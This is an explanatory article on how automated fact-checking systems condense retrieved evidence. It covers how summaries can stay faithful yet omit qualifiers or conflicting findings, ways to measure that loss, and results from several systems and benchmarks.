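# Evidence condensation in automated fact-checking: how summaries lose context and how the loss can be detected

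## What evidence condensation is and what can go wrong

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim holds up against evidence. A typical system searches the web or a fixed collection for relevant documents, compares the claim with them and returns a label such as "supported" or "refuted". The search often returns far more text than the final judge, a language model or a person, can use, so many systems shorten it first. Evidence condensation is any step that shortens the retrieved text by selecting parts of it, summarising it or compressing it. This can leave out a condition or a conflicting study even when every sentence in the shortened version is true, and the verdict is then based on a simpler account of the evidence than the one in the documents.

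### From claim to verdict

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives the usual description of the process, dividing it into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) still treats those four tasks as the standard pipeline.

Claim detection selects the statements worth checking. In Guo and colleagues' example, a statement about how many Americans had COVID-19 in a given month is worth checking, but "water is wet" is not. Some researchers instead select statements that can be checked against available evidence, which excludes matters of taste and private facts such as when someone woke up.

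Retrieval then looks for text that supports or contradicts the claim. The text a system retrieves for one claim is called its evidence set, and its size varies widely. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, which describes their entry in a competition on generating fact-checking articles automatically, Truong and Tian (2026) counted the articles that professional fact-checkers had cited for 200 claims. The number ranged from 2 to 94 per claim, with a median of 6. The median article had 867 words and the longest had more than 148,000. Professionals had already sifted these articles, which is not true of the results of a raw web search.

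Condensation comes between retrieval and verdict. Guo and colleagues do not list it as a separate stage, but it is common. *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a sentence-selection step in 68 of the 156 papers it reviewed that build or evaluate verification systems.

The condensation step is easy to see in *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025), a fact-checking system built around a small language model. The model writes search queries, and a search engine returns articles. The model then summarises each article separately, discards those that do not help, and merges the remaining summaries into a single analysis. If the analysis reveals a gap, the system searches again; otherwise the model uses the analysis to assign a verdict. An article therefore goes through two rounds of shortening before it affects the verdict. Putta and colleagues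 tested the system on 100 claims, switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning in one module at a time. Accuracy fell from 75% to 66% without reasoning in the summarising module, and to 65% without it in the verdict module. This suggests that careful condensation matters about as much to accuracy as careful judging, although the sample was small and the experiment measured verdicts, not lost content.

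Other systems select passages without rewriting them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines one such fact-checker. Each search returns up to 40 candidate passages, but the model that gives the verdict (the reader model) receives at most eight, with a combined limit of 16,000 characters. The program repeats the selection whenever new candidates arrive, so a new passage can push out one already chosen. The reader model has no access to anything left out.

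The last task, justification, explains the verdict to a reader. Guo and colleagues note that some systems treat it as a form of summarisation, so this step may condense the evidence again. They consider a justification good if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong verdict. A system that based its verdict on an incomplete summary can therefore accurately explain its reasoning and still leave the reader unaware of the missing evidence.

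### Verdict labels

The simplest scheme has two labels, true and false. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted", because many systems never assess whether the evidence is reliable. Of the 65 data sets that Zerong and colleagues examined, seventeen use two labels, most use a third, "not enough information", and the rest add labels such as "partially supported" or "misleading".

Journalists often grade more finely. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, uses six ratings, which Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defines roughly as follows.

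| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but leaves out important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

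Four of the six rating definitions depend on which facts a statement leaves out. If condensation removes those facts from the evidence too, a checker cannot tell "Mostly True" from "Mostly False".

AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a widely used collection of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, adds a label for such cases, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", to the usual three. It covers claims on which sources legitimately disagree and technically true claims that mislead by excluding important context. Only 6% to 8% of the claims have this label, so a system that never used it would lose little overall accuracy. Data sets with three labels have no label for conflicts, so Pavlíček and colleagues had to count them as "not enough information".

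Systems do badly on these claims. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, point out that no entry in the second public AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either the "not enough evidence" or the "conflicting" class. Condensation is not the only cause, since the original AVeriTeC baseline almost never got the conflicting verdict right even when given the evidence human annotators had collected.

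People also find the boundaries between verdicts hard to judge. Zerong and colleagues had two annotators label 50 health claims using sentences that other people had already selected as relevant, and the two agreed on 76% of the claims. One annotator found partial support for the claim that antibiotics speed up healing in a sentence reporting that only 5 patients in 100 benefit. Anyone measuring how often condensation changes a verdict has to account for this much disagreement about what the verdict should be.

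### Why systems shorten the evidence

Limits on time and computing power are the most obvious reasons to condense evidence. The rules described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025) limited each system to a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory and at most one minute per claim. The AVeriTeC store holds roughly 1,000 web articles for each claim, and no system could put all of them through a large model in that time. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which summarised documents to improve the quality of its evidence and stored its verdict model at lower numerical precision to meet the limits. The system had the shortest runtime of the top three.

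A second constraint is that a language model accepts only so much text at once. Truong and Tian selected sentences partly to make the evidence fit. Newer models accept much longer inputs, and designers choose many of the limits themselves. The eight-passage system, for example, has a limit of 16,000 characters, about three articles of the median length that Truong and Tian found.

Irrelevant text can also mislead a model even when it all fits easily in the model's input. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested this with a system that checks claims against news articles from the web. Keeping only the relevant documents raised the system's macro F1 by 14.7%. (F1 combines how often the system is right when it assigns a label with how many of that label's true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average across all labels.) This is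 good evidence for discarding irrelevant documents, but weaker evidence for cutting sentences from relevant ones, which the experiment did not test.

Condensing evidence also saves human readers time. A professional check takes hours or days, as Guo and colleagues note, and a false claim can spread widely in that time. Ninety-four articles of median length total about 80,000 words, which take more than five hours to read at 250 words a minute.

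Short, well-chosen evidence can greatly improve a model's accuracy, but some of the gain may come from verdicts included in that evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models to rate more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's scale. Standard models with no evidence reached a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Supplying a few short summaries of PolitiFact articles raised macro F1 by 233% on average across the models. But each summary also contained PolitiFact's verdict, and the search usually found the summary for the claim in question, so a model could often copy the answer. The result shows that finding an existing fact-check is valuable, but leaves open whether a summary of evidence that no fact-checker has assessed would work as well.

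### Invention, distortion and omission

DeVerna and colleagues checked 100 of their summaries against the original articles. One of the two reviewers rated all 100 faithful, and the other rated 97 faithful and found minor inaccuracies in three. The reviewers were looking for errors and made-up content, so a summary that left out half the relevant facts could have passed.

A summary can fail by inventing, distorting or omitting content. We can describe each failure in terms of propositions, which are self-contained statements that someone could check one at a time. Invented content is a proposition with no basis in the source. Distorted content has a basis in the source, but the summary changes it, for instance by altering a number or turning "may" into "does". An omission is a needed proposition or qualifier that the source contains but the summary leaves out. A qualifier is a condition,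 date, population, quantity or hedge that limits when a statement holds.

Invention and distortion leave something on the page. A checker can take each sentence of the summary, go to the source and look for support. An omission leaves nothing to look up, so the checker has to start from the source and know which parts of it mattered. That is why two separate measures are necessary:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{propositions in the summary that the source supports}}{\text{all propositions in the summary}}$$

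$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{needed propositions that the summary preserves}}{\text{all propositions needed for the verdict}}$$

Invention and distortion lower faithfulness. Omission lowers coverage and can leave faithfulness at a perfect score.

"Coverage" has other meanings in this field. The competition that Truong and Tian entered scored articles on "evidence coverage", meaning how fully they cited the documents supplied. Truong and Tian's program appended a sentence listing the sources it had set aside as empty or useless, and they scored 0.902 against 0.329 for the organisers' baseline. They acknowledge that this does not reflect real engagement with those sources. Listing a source this way preserves none of its propositions, so it would not increase coverage as defined above.

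Many omissions are harmless, such as leaving out a trial's name or a repeated finding. An omission is harmful when it oversimplifies the source, so that the remaining text supports a stronger or simpler conclusion than the source does.

### An invented example

The following claim, drug and trials are all invented. Suppose that a system has to check the claim "The drug halves the risk of stroke", and that its evidence set contains four relevant findings:

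- (a) In one trial, 2% of treated patients and 4% of untreated patients had strokes.
- (b) That trial covered only patients over 65 with high blood pressure.
- (c) A second trial found no difference.
- (d) Serious bleeding rose from 1% to 3% among treated patients.

Together, these call for a mixed verdict. One trial found the halving in one group of patients, and another trial did not find it. The side effect also matters, because out of 1,000 treated patients, 20 fewer would have a stroke and 20 more would have a serious bleed. AVeriTeC's label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" would fit, and PolitiFact's "Half True" might too.

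Suppose the summary keeps only (a). Its single proposition is correct, so its faithfulness is 1 of 1. It preserves one of the four propositions needed for the verdict, so its coverage is 1 of 4. A reader model given only this summary would be justified in answering "supported", since 2% is half of 4%.

| The summary keeps | Faithfulness | Coverage | Verdict that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), (b), (c), (d) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Mixed |
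| (a) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 | Supported |
| (c) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 | Refuted |
| (a), (b) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | Supported for one group of patients |
| (a), (c) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | Mixed |

Faithfulness is perfect in every row. Coverage is more informative, but it is the same for (a) alone and (c) alone, although the two lead to opposite verdicts, because it counts propositions without weighing their importance. The count also depends on who draws up the list. A strict reader could object that bleeding has no bearing on whether the drug halves the risk of *stroke*, drop (d) from the list, and put the coverage of (a) at 1 of 3. A checker in PolitiFact's tradition, who asks what impression the claim leaves, would keep (d).

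Wording can also turn an omission into a distortion. "In one trial, 2% of treated and 4% of untreated patients had strokes" is still accurate if (b) is left out. "The drug cuts the risk of stroke from 4% to 2%" is not, because it applies a result the source reports for one group to everyone. A careful faithfulness check might catch the second sentence but can't catch the first, which is accurate.

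A claim-focused summary keeps only what bears on the claim, which does not remove the danger and may increase it. Finding (a) matches the claim most closely, while (d) does not mention stroke, so a program that ranks sentences by their similarity to the claim would probably drop (d) early. The fact-checker's own software would then be leaving out an inconvenient fact, as do the speakers studied in research on half-truth detection. The system would publish a verdict of "supported" with a justification that quotes the 2% and the 4% correctly, and anyone who compared that justification with the trial report would find no error. The system therefore needs a way to detect what its summary has left out.

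## How a fact-checking system shortens its evidence

Most fact-checking systems condense their evidence in several steps, and each step can lose different information. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the earliest systems to go from a raw web search to a verdict. Its language models are old, but many later systems follow much the same plan, and Chen and colleagues recorded how much text remained after each step.

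### From 70,000 words to 250

The system checks political claims that PolitiFact has already rated, so its verdicts can be compared with those of professionals. To simulate checking a new claim, Chen and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites and any page published after the claim. The system works in five steps.

1. A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, turns the claim into ten yes/no questions. One claim in the data held that emergency-room visits for illnesses such as salmonella spiked after San Francisco banned plastic grocery bags. The model's questions included whether the city had banned the bags, whether such visits had increased, and whether the ban had caused the increase.
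2. The program sends each question to the Bing search engine and takes ten documents per question. Different questions often return the same page, and about a third of the pages can't be downloaded because of paywalls, file formats or blocks on automated access.
3. The program cuts the documents into overlapping spans of 30 words and scores each span with BM25, a formula that counts the words a span shares with a query and gives more weight to rare ones. It keeps the ten best spans, adds 150 words of the surrounding text on each side, and merges any that overlap. It then ranks the documents by their best span and keeps the top four.
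4. The language model summarises each of the four documents separately, in one or two sentences, keeping only what bears on the claim.
5. A classifier reads the claim and the four summaries and picks one of PolitiFact's six ratings. This is a smaller model, DeBERTa-large, which Chen and colleagues trained on 800 rated claims.

On average, the evidence for one claim shrinks as follows.

| After this step | Documents | Words |
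|---|---|---|
| Web search | 45.0 | 70,245 |
| Selection of spans | 7.7 | 2,710 |
| Summaries of the top four documents | 4.0 | 251 |

The compression rate (the original length divided by the shortened length) is about 280. Almost all of the cutting happens before the language model summarises anything. Selecting spans removes 96% of the words purely by matching vocabulary. A page explaining that hospitals had changed how they record salmonella cases could matter a great deal to the claim about plastic bags and still share few words with any of the ten questions.

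The extra 150 words on each side help preserve qualifiers, which often appear near the sentences they limit. They also make the choice of query less important. Chen and colleagues ranked the spans by their similarity to the original claim, to questions written by people, or to PolitiFact's own justification. Accuracy stayed between 31.5% and 33.0%, with no statistically significant differences.

Chen and colleagues first tried producing a single summary of all the documents. In a pilot study, the model often added verdicts, such as "therefore, the claim is refuted by the document", which were less reliable than the classifier's. So they had the model summarise each document separately and told it not to judge the claim. The drawback is that no step before the classifier compares the documents with one another.

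In one of Chen and colleagues' worked examples, a politician had claimed in 2021 that no other country sees as many gun deaths as the United States, "and it's not even close". Three of the four summaries gave overall American death rates, which were 11.8, 3.96 and 4.43 per 100,000 people. The highest figure probably includes suicides and the other two probably don't, but all of the summaries omit that qualifier. They also give rates, while the claim was about the number of deaths. Chen and colleagues mark all of these summaries as faithful. The system rated the claim "Half True", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False".

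### What the summaries did for accuracy

To see how much each part of the system contributed, Chen and colleagues changed one part at a time and measured the results on 200 test claims. They tried giving the summarising model a zero-shot prompt, which contains only instructions, and a few-shot prompt, which adds worked examples, in this case four summaries the researchers wrote by hand.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | Correct within one rating | Macro F1 |
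|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 25.5% | 68.0% | 27.5 |
| Claim and selected text, not summarised | 29.0% | 66.0% | 26.3 |
| Claim and zero-shot summaries | 33.0% | 74.5% | 34.5 |
| Claim and few-shot summaries | 35.0% | 76.5% | 36.2 |
| Claim and PolitiFact's justification | 57.5% | 93.0% | 57.8 |

The zero-shot summaries were significantly better than the claim alone on every measure. Their advantage over unsummarised text is less certain, because the difference in accuracy is only four percentage points, or eight claims out of 200, and is not significant. The differences in the other two columns and in the average distance from the correct rating are significant. The few-shot summaries scored slightly higher than the zero-shot ones, but the difference was not significant on any measure.

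The comparison with unsummarised text was also uneven, because DeBERTa could read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or roughly 400 words of English. The summaries fit within that limit, but most of the selected text did not, so the program cut it off. Chen and colleagues give this as one likely reason for the poor result. The other is that the classifier had trouble finding the relevant details in a long passage. A current model can read all 2,710 words at once, so part of the gain from summarising may have disappeared.

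The gain also depended on which model gave the verdict. When Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT instead of the trained classifier, adding the summaries lowered its accuracy from 32.0% with the claim alone to 24.5%. They suspect that it relied on knowledge from its training and made poor use of the evidence. A change in verdict accuracy is therefore only weak evidence of whether a summary kept the right content.

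Changes to the search had larger effects than changes to the summaries. When the system searched for the claim itself instead of the ten questions, accuracy dropped to 24.5%, slightly below the result with no evidence. When Chen and colleagues lifted the restrictions on dates and fact-checking sites, while still excluding PolitiFact, accuracy rose to 49.0%. The system could then find other organisations' fact-checks, in which a professional had already selected and weighed the evidence.

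### What the summaries covered

Verdicts test a summary only indirectly, so Chen and colleagues also paid crowd workers to compare 200 summaries, covering 50 claims, with their source documents. The workers sorted the summaries into four categories.

| Summaries | Faithful | Minor error | Major error | Completely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Few-shot | 82.5% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 2.5% |

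One major error changed a statement about 94% of student *loans* into one about 94% of *borrowers*. The workers often disagreed about how serious an error was. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A separate test came close to measuring coverage by asking crowd workers whether they could answer 161 yes/no questions from the summaries for the 50 claims. Annotators in an earlier project had written the questions to bring out the points PolitiFact considered in reaching its verdicts. With the few-shot summaries, the workers could answer 42.9% of the questions fully and 21.1% partly, and could not answer the remaining 36.0%. Of the 50 claims, 36 had at least one question they could not answer.

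Chen and colleagues then combined the two sets of judgements and found that faithful summaries often had incomplete coverage. All of the summaries were faithful for 28 of the 50 claims, but for 18 of those 28, they left at least one question unanswerable. Only four claims had both entirely faithful summaries and a full answer to every question.

The zero-shot summaries seemed to cover more, since the workers could fully answer 47.8% of the questions with them. But they also contained more errors, and Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the additional answers came from invented content. For one summary in the evaluation, the claim being checked was that people with COVID-19 antibodies can't transmit the virus. The document was about the disease's long-term effects, yet the summary contained a statement from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about antibodies and transmission.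 That statement would answer a question a fact-checker needs to ask, but it had no basis in the document. A coverage score should therefore count a proposition only if both the source and the summary contain it.

The 36% of questions without an answer can't all count as omissions by the summariser. Sometimes the search never found the answer, so condensation could not have removed it. In other cases the answer may have been in the downloaded pages but outside the selected spans, or in the selected spans but not in the summary. Chen and colleagues examined the failures and mainly blame the search. For some claims, only fact-checking sites had the information, and a checker would otherwise have had to phone or email someone. For others, the model had not generated a question that would have led to the right page.

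That explanation fits the large effects of changing the search, but the experiment can't confirm it because the workers judged only the summaries. Nobody counted how many of the roughly 58 unanswerable questions had an answer somewhere in the 70,000 words. To find out, people would have to try answering the same questions from the full documents, the selected spans and the summaries. An answer they could find in the documents but not in the spans was lost in selection, and one they could find in the spans but not in the summary was lost in summarising.

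### Other ways to condense

Chen and colleagues' system combines extractive span selection, which keeps pieces of the original text, with an abstractive summariser, which writes new text. Researchers have since built specialised tools of both kinds, mostly for question answering, where a model answers a question from retrieved documents.

EXIT (2024) and Provence (2025) shorten evidence by selecting sentences. EXIT scores each sentence for its usefulness in answering the question, using the rest of the document as context, which helps with a sentence that begins "It also found". Provence processes the question and passage together, labels each token as worth keeping or not, and keeps the sentences in which most tokens are labeled worth keeping. Neither tool can write new sentences, but either could keep "Strokes fell by half" and discard the next sentence, "The trial enrolled only patients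 over 65".

LLMLingua-2 (2024) shortens text by deleting individual tokens. It uses a small model trained to predict which words GPT-4 would keep, based on meeting transcripts that GPT-4 had shortened by removing words without adding or changing any. The output reads like a telegram. The tool doesn't use the question, so one shortened version can serve many questions. The method is extractive because every remaining word comes from the source, but deleting "not" or "in mice" can still give a sentence a meaning the source never had.

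RECOMP (2023) and BRIEF-Pro (2025) train smaller models to write summaries. For RECOMP's abstractive version, the developers had a large model write summaries and checked whether each one helped a reader model with its task. The small model learned to imitate the helpful summaries and to return nothing where the large model's summary had not helped. BRIEF-Pro handles much longer inputs, of more than 10,000 words, and lets the user set the number of sentences in the summary.

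All these tools work the same way in fact-checking, but the goal they are trained for suits it less well. Many questions can be answered with one or two sentences, while a verdict can depend on whether *all* the relevant evidence points the same way. A compressor trained on whether the reader model reaches the expected answer learns to keep the sentences that contain that answer. This training doesn't reward keeping a second study that disagrees, unless the expected answer reflects the disagreement.

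Another method, designed specifically for fact-checking, consolidates the evidence into question-answer pairs. Many systems built for the AVeriTeC competition store their evidence this way. One of them, HerO, generates questions separately for each of its ten best sentences, so the questions are often nearly identical and sometimes off topic. *GQC* (Zhou, Pop and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving a language model all the questions for a claim at once. The model marks the irrelevant ones and groups the rest, putting together questions that the same sentence could answer. It then rewrites each group as a single question, and the program joins the original answers without changing their wording.

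Zhou and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones on the claims in AVeriTeC's development set. In the table, evidence recall is the share of reference question-answer pairs that a scoring model finds in the system's evidence. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims with both a correct verdict and evidence recall of at least 0.25.

| Treatment of the question-answer pairs | Evidence recall | AVeriTeC score |
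|---|---|---|
| None (HerO) | 0.540 | 0.278 |
| Remove irrelevant pairs | 0.553 | 0.278 |
| Rewrite each question separately | 0.434 | 0.216 |
| Group, then rewrite each group | 0.566 | 0.312 |

Rewriting the questions one at a time pulled some of them off topic. For a claim that UNESCO had declared the Nadar community the most ancient race in the world, one original question asked whether a particular UNESCO declaration said so. The rewritten question asked about the community's historical and cultural background and didn't mention UNESCO or an ancient race. This happened even though the model was given the claim for each rewrite.

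Joining the answers word for word, rather than summarising them, keeps both answers side by side when two sources answer the same question differently. Removing "irrelevant" questions is riskier, because a question about a side effect or a rival explanation can look irrelevant to a narrowly worded claim. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

AVeriTeC scores also depend heavily on the scoring model. The consolidated evidence scored 0.312 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer. On one fixed set of predictions, a 32-billion-parameter scorer produced 0.254, and two scorers with seven and eight billion parameters produced exactly zero because they could not match the facts reliably. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they used the same scorer.

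### Gains in recent fact-checking systems

Yoon and colleagues, the runners-up in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, condense each document twice. A model first summarises it in one paragraph without reference to the claim. The model then writes a question about the summary and rewrites the summary as an answer, keeping only what the question requires. The team measured evidence recall after each step, using 3, 5 or 10 documents.

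| Evidence | 3 documents | 5 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 0.370 | 0.487 | 0.522 |
| Summaries | 0.483 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| Summaries rewritten as answers | 0.501 | 0.514 | 0.556 |

Summarising raised recall with three or five documents and lowered it with ten. An accurate summary can't contain more of the evidence than its source document, so the scoring model most likely missed facts in the longer texts that it found in the shorter ones. The same may have happened when Zhou and colleagues removed pairs and recall rose slightly. When a language model measures coverage, a higher score after condensation may partly reflect that shorter text is easier for the model to process.

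*TIFIN at CheckThat! 2025* (Hazarika, Devadiga and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking claims about numbers and dates that shortens its evidence far more. The system came third in English in that year's CheckThat! competition. A language model condenses five retrieved documents into one summary of at most 35 words, and a DeBERTa classifier then labels the claim true, false or conflicting. The classifier had already been trained on other data to recognise entailment, which means that if one text is true, another must be true as well.

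On the competition's validation claims, the summaries raised macro F1 from 0.551 to 0.588. The gains were smaller with three, seven or ten documents. Shortening the summary to 15 words lowered the score to 0.568, which Hazarika and colleagues attribute to lost context. Lengthening it to 50 words lowered the score to 0.559, which they attribute to noise. It would be surprising if fifteen extra words did that much harm, and they report no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. Adding training claims translated from Arabic and Spanish helped much more than summarising, raising macro F1 to 0.686.

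Hazarika and colleagues instructed the summariser to leave out "unnecessary context or hedging". This is risky for a claim about numbers, because words such as "about", "up to" and "preliminary" are hedges, and a verdict can depend on them. The researchers also told the summariser to include the main points from both sides when the evidence conflicts, which may offset some of the risk.

The results don't settle how summaries affect conflicting claims, which are the most vulnerable to a one-sided summary. One table shows the F1 for these claims rising from 0.482 to 0.530 with summaries. Another table, for what appears to be the same system with the same overall score, gives 0.473, which would be a slight fall. The average improved either way.

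In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) used summaries mainly for an earlier task, deciding whether a statement can be checked at all. Their program looks up the people, places and organisations in a statement on Wikipedia and has a language model condense the results to about 150 words. They compared these summaries with the unsummarised Wikipedia text in twelve combinations of data set, model and training method. Summaries by GPT-4o gave higher accuracy in eight of the twelve, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.7 percentage points to a gain of 5.2. The effect of the unsummarised text varied much more, from −7 to +11 points compared with giving no context.

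Three annotators rated summaries for 40 of the statements on a scale from 1 to 3. GPT-4o's summaries averaged 2.93 for relevance but only 1.62 for usefulness in deciding whether a statement is checkable. A summary can evidently stay on topic and still lack the detail needed for a decision. Reaching a verdict requires different information, so the exact ratings don't carry over to summaries used for verdicts.

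Li and colleagues ran one test on verdicts. GPT-4o labelled 6,666 claims from FEVER, a large data set of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia, as supported or refuted. Adding the summaries raised F1 for supported claims from 88.4 to 89.5. The model recognised more of the true claims, but precision, the share of its "supported" verdicts that were correct, fell from 91.0% to 88.0%. Since half of the claims were false, this means the model accepted about 415 false claims with the summaries, up from about 280 without them. Li and colleagues did not test unsummarised text on FEVER, so condensation may not be the cause. The result still suggests that background information about a claim's subject can make the claim itself look better supported.

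DeVerna and colleagues reported the largest gain, an average rise of 233% in macro F1, using PolitiFact summaries that included the verdicts. GPT-3.5 wrote these summaries from prompts that contained the verdict, and the right summary was among the first three search results for 96% of the claims. With up to nine summaries, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.90.

Chen and colleagues' experiment with PolitiFact's justifications gives a rough idea of how useful such text is without the verdict. After they removed the sentence containing the rating, their classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.58. The models and claims differ, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.90 does not measure copying exactly.

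### Whether long input windows make condensation unnecessary

Current models can read hundreds of pages at a time, so a designer might reasonably skip the summaries and supply the documents whole.

The 2025 AVeriTeC competition gives this idea some support. The winning system, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), retrieves whole documents instead of sentences and passes them to a model with a long input window. Its developers attribute their success mostly to that choice, along with a recent model large enough to use nearly all of the time allowed. The system scored 0.332 and took 54 seconds per claim, while the system by Yoon and colleagues, which summarised its documents, scored 0.271 and took 29 seconds. The two systems differ in too many ways for the scores to isolate the effect of summarising. However, Yoon and colleagues' own tests also found that retrieving ten full documents gave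 higher evidence recall than retrieving ten single sentences (0.522 against 0.374).

Hazarika and colleagues found that more text does not always help. They had eight language models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, judge numerical claims directly from the evidence. As the number of documents rose from three to ten, performance stayed flat or slowly declined, especially on true and conflicting claims. The researchers suggest that the models overlooked information in the middle of long inputs. But these models performed poorly overall, and the best result, a macro F1 of 0.49, came from a model with three billion parameters. Today's leading models are far more capable, so the same limit may not apply to them.

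None of these experiments tested one strong, current model on both the full evidence set and a condensed version, with everything else held equal. The evidence so far suggests only that long context windows remove the need to cut text off at 512 tokens and weaken the case for trimming documents that a search has already found relevant. Systems still have to select documents. If the 1,000 or so articles in the AVeriTeC store for each claim were as long as the pages that Chen and colleagues downloaded, they would total about 1.5 million words, more than a million-token window can hold.

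Long context windows don't help human readers either. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than four and a half hours to read everything that Chen and colleagues' system downloaded for one claim, and one minute to read the four summaries.

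## Which parts of the evidence get lost

Chen and colleagues could not tell how many questions went unanswered because of the summariser, because nobody had listed what the source documents contained. *KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 4,102 cases, each with a question, a source text of about 3,100 tokens, and a list of the propositions in that text that a complete answer needs. A program shortens the text, and a language model then checks which of the listed propositions the shortened version still contains.

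The test comes from research on context compression for question answering. The amount of text, 3,100 tokens or roughly 2,400 words, is similar to what a fact-checking summariser handles. Chen and colleagues' system had about 2,700 words left after selecting spans. But unlike a claim, a question doesn't propose an answer, so these cases can't measure whether a summariser favours evidence that resembles the claim.

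### Three arrangements of evidence

Man and colleagues built their cases around three arrangements of evidence that ordinary question-answering data rarely contains.

In 900 "parallel" cases, a name in the question has two possible meanings, and the text contains a separate chain of facts for each. A fact-checker would face the same problem with the claim "Georgia has more than ten million people", which is true of the American state but false of the country. A good summary gives both populations and makes clear which place each belongs to.

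In 1,364 "conditional" cases, one of the needed facts holds only under a stated condition. For example, in the trial, the invented stroke drug halved the risk only in patients over 65 with high blood pressure. In one of the benchmark's own cases, a survey from the last century counted 45,000 species of wildlife in a fictional region, but according to the text, other surveys reached different numbers. A summary that gives the figure of 45,000 without mentioning the survey has lost the qualifier.

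The other 1,838 cases are "imbalanced". The question has three or four valid answers, and the text supports some of them at length but states at least one in only one sentence. For the stroke drug, this would mean nine articles about the trial that found a benefit and one sentence about the trial that found none. In one case, the question is about time limits for returning online purchases. The text covers the rules in the European Union, China and Japan in detail, but mentions only once that Australian law gives buyers no automatic right to return something because they changed their minds. Without that sentence, a checker would have no evidence against the claim that online shoppers everywhere have such a right.

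In the parallel and conditional cases, the researchers replaced real names with fictional ones so that a model could not fill in missing information from memory.

### All-proposition recall

The main score is called all-proposition recall, or All-Rec. For a case with $n$ needed propositions, let $z_i$ be 1 if the summary preserves proposition $i$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{All-Rec} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} z_i = z_1 \times z_2 \times \dots \times z_n$$

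One missing proposition makes the whole product zero. A compressor's overall score is therefore the share of cases in which it preserved everything.

Requiring every needed proposition to survive is much stricter than measuring average coverage. Suppose a case has four needed propositions and each survives independently with probability 0.9. Average coverage is then 90%, but all four survive in only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of cases. With eight propositions, as in the longest parallel cases, the figure is 43%. To keep all four propositions in 90% of cases, a compressor would have to preserve each one about 97% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real losses are not independent. A summariser that overlooks one meaning of a name, for example, tends to lose several facts about it together.

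Such a strict score makes sense when the verdict depends on every proposition, but less so for some of the science questions. For example, on the question of which theories could explain why neutrinos have mass, a summary that covers three of the four theories scores the same as an empty one.

### How much the compressors kept

Man and colleagues tested four specialised compressors and 13 general language models. The table shows how often some of them preserved every needed proposition.

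| Compressor | Parallel | Conditional | Imbalanced, science | Imbalanced, policy | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 65.8% | 66.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.8% | 70.0% | 45.5% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.9% | 37.0% | 60.3% | 22.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 29.3% | 15.2% | 29.8% | 24.7% |
| BRIEF-Pro (abstractive) | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
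| EXIT (extractive) | 3.0% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| RECOMP (extractive) | 1.4% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| RECOMP (abstractive) | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Even the best model, Gemma-4-31B, lost something necessary in a third of the cases. Input limits can't explain this, because every general model in the test could read at least 32,000 tokens, ten times the length of a typical case.

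The general models also had help that they would rarely get in practice. Their prompts included worked examples and a warning about the danger in each set of cases, such as an instruction to preserve all possible interpretations of a name. Without the worked examples, Gemma-4-31B's score on conditional cases fell from 71.2% to 45.4%. It is usually unclear in advance whether the evidence for a claim contains an ambiguous name or a crucial condition, so a fact-checking system can't choose the right warning. The specialised compressors had neither the warnings nor the examples, and their developers had trained them mainly for simpler questions, which partly explains why they all scored below 10%.

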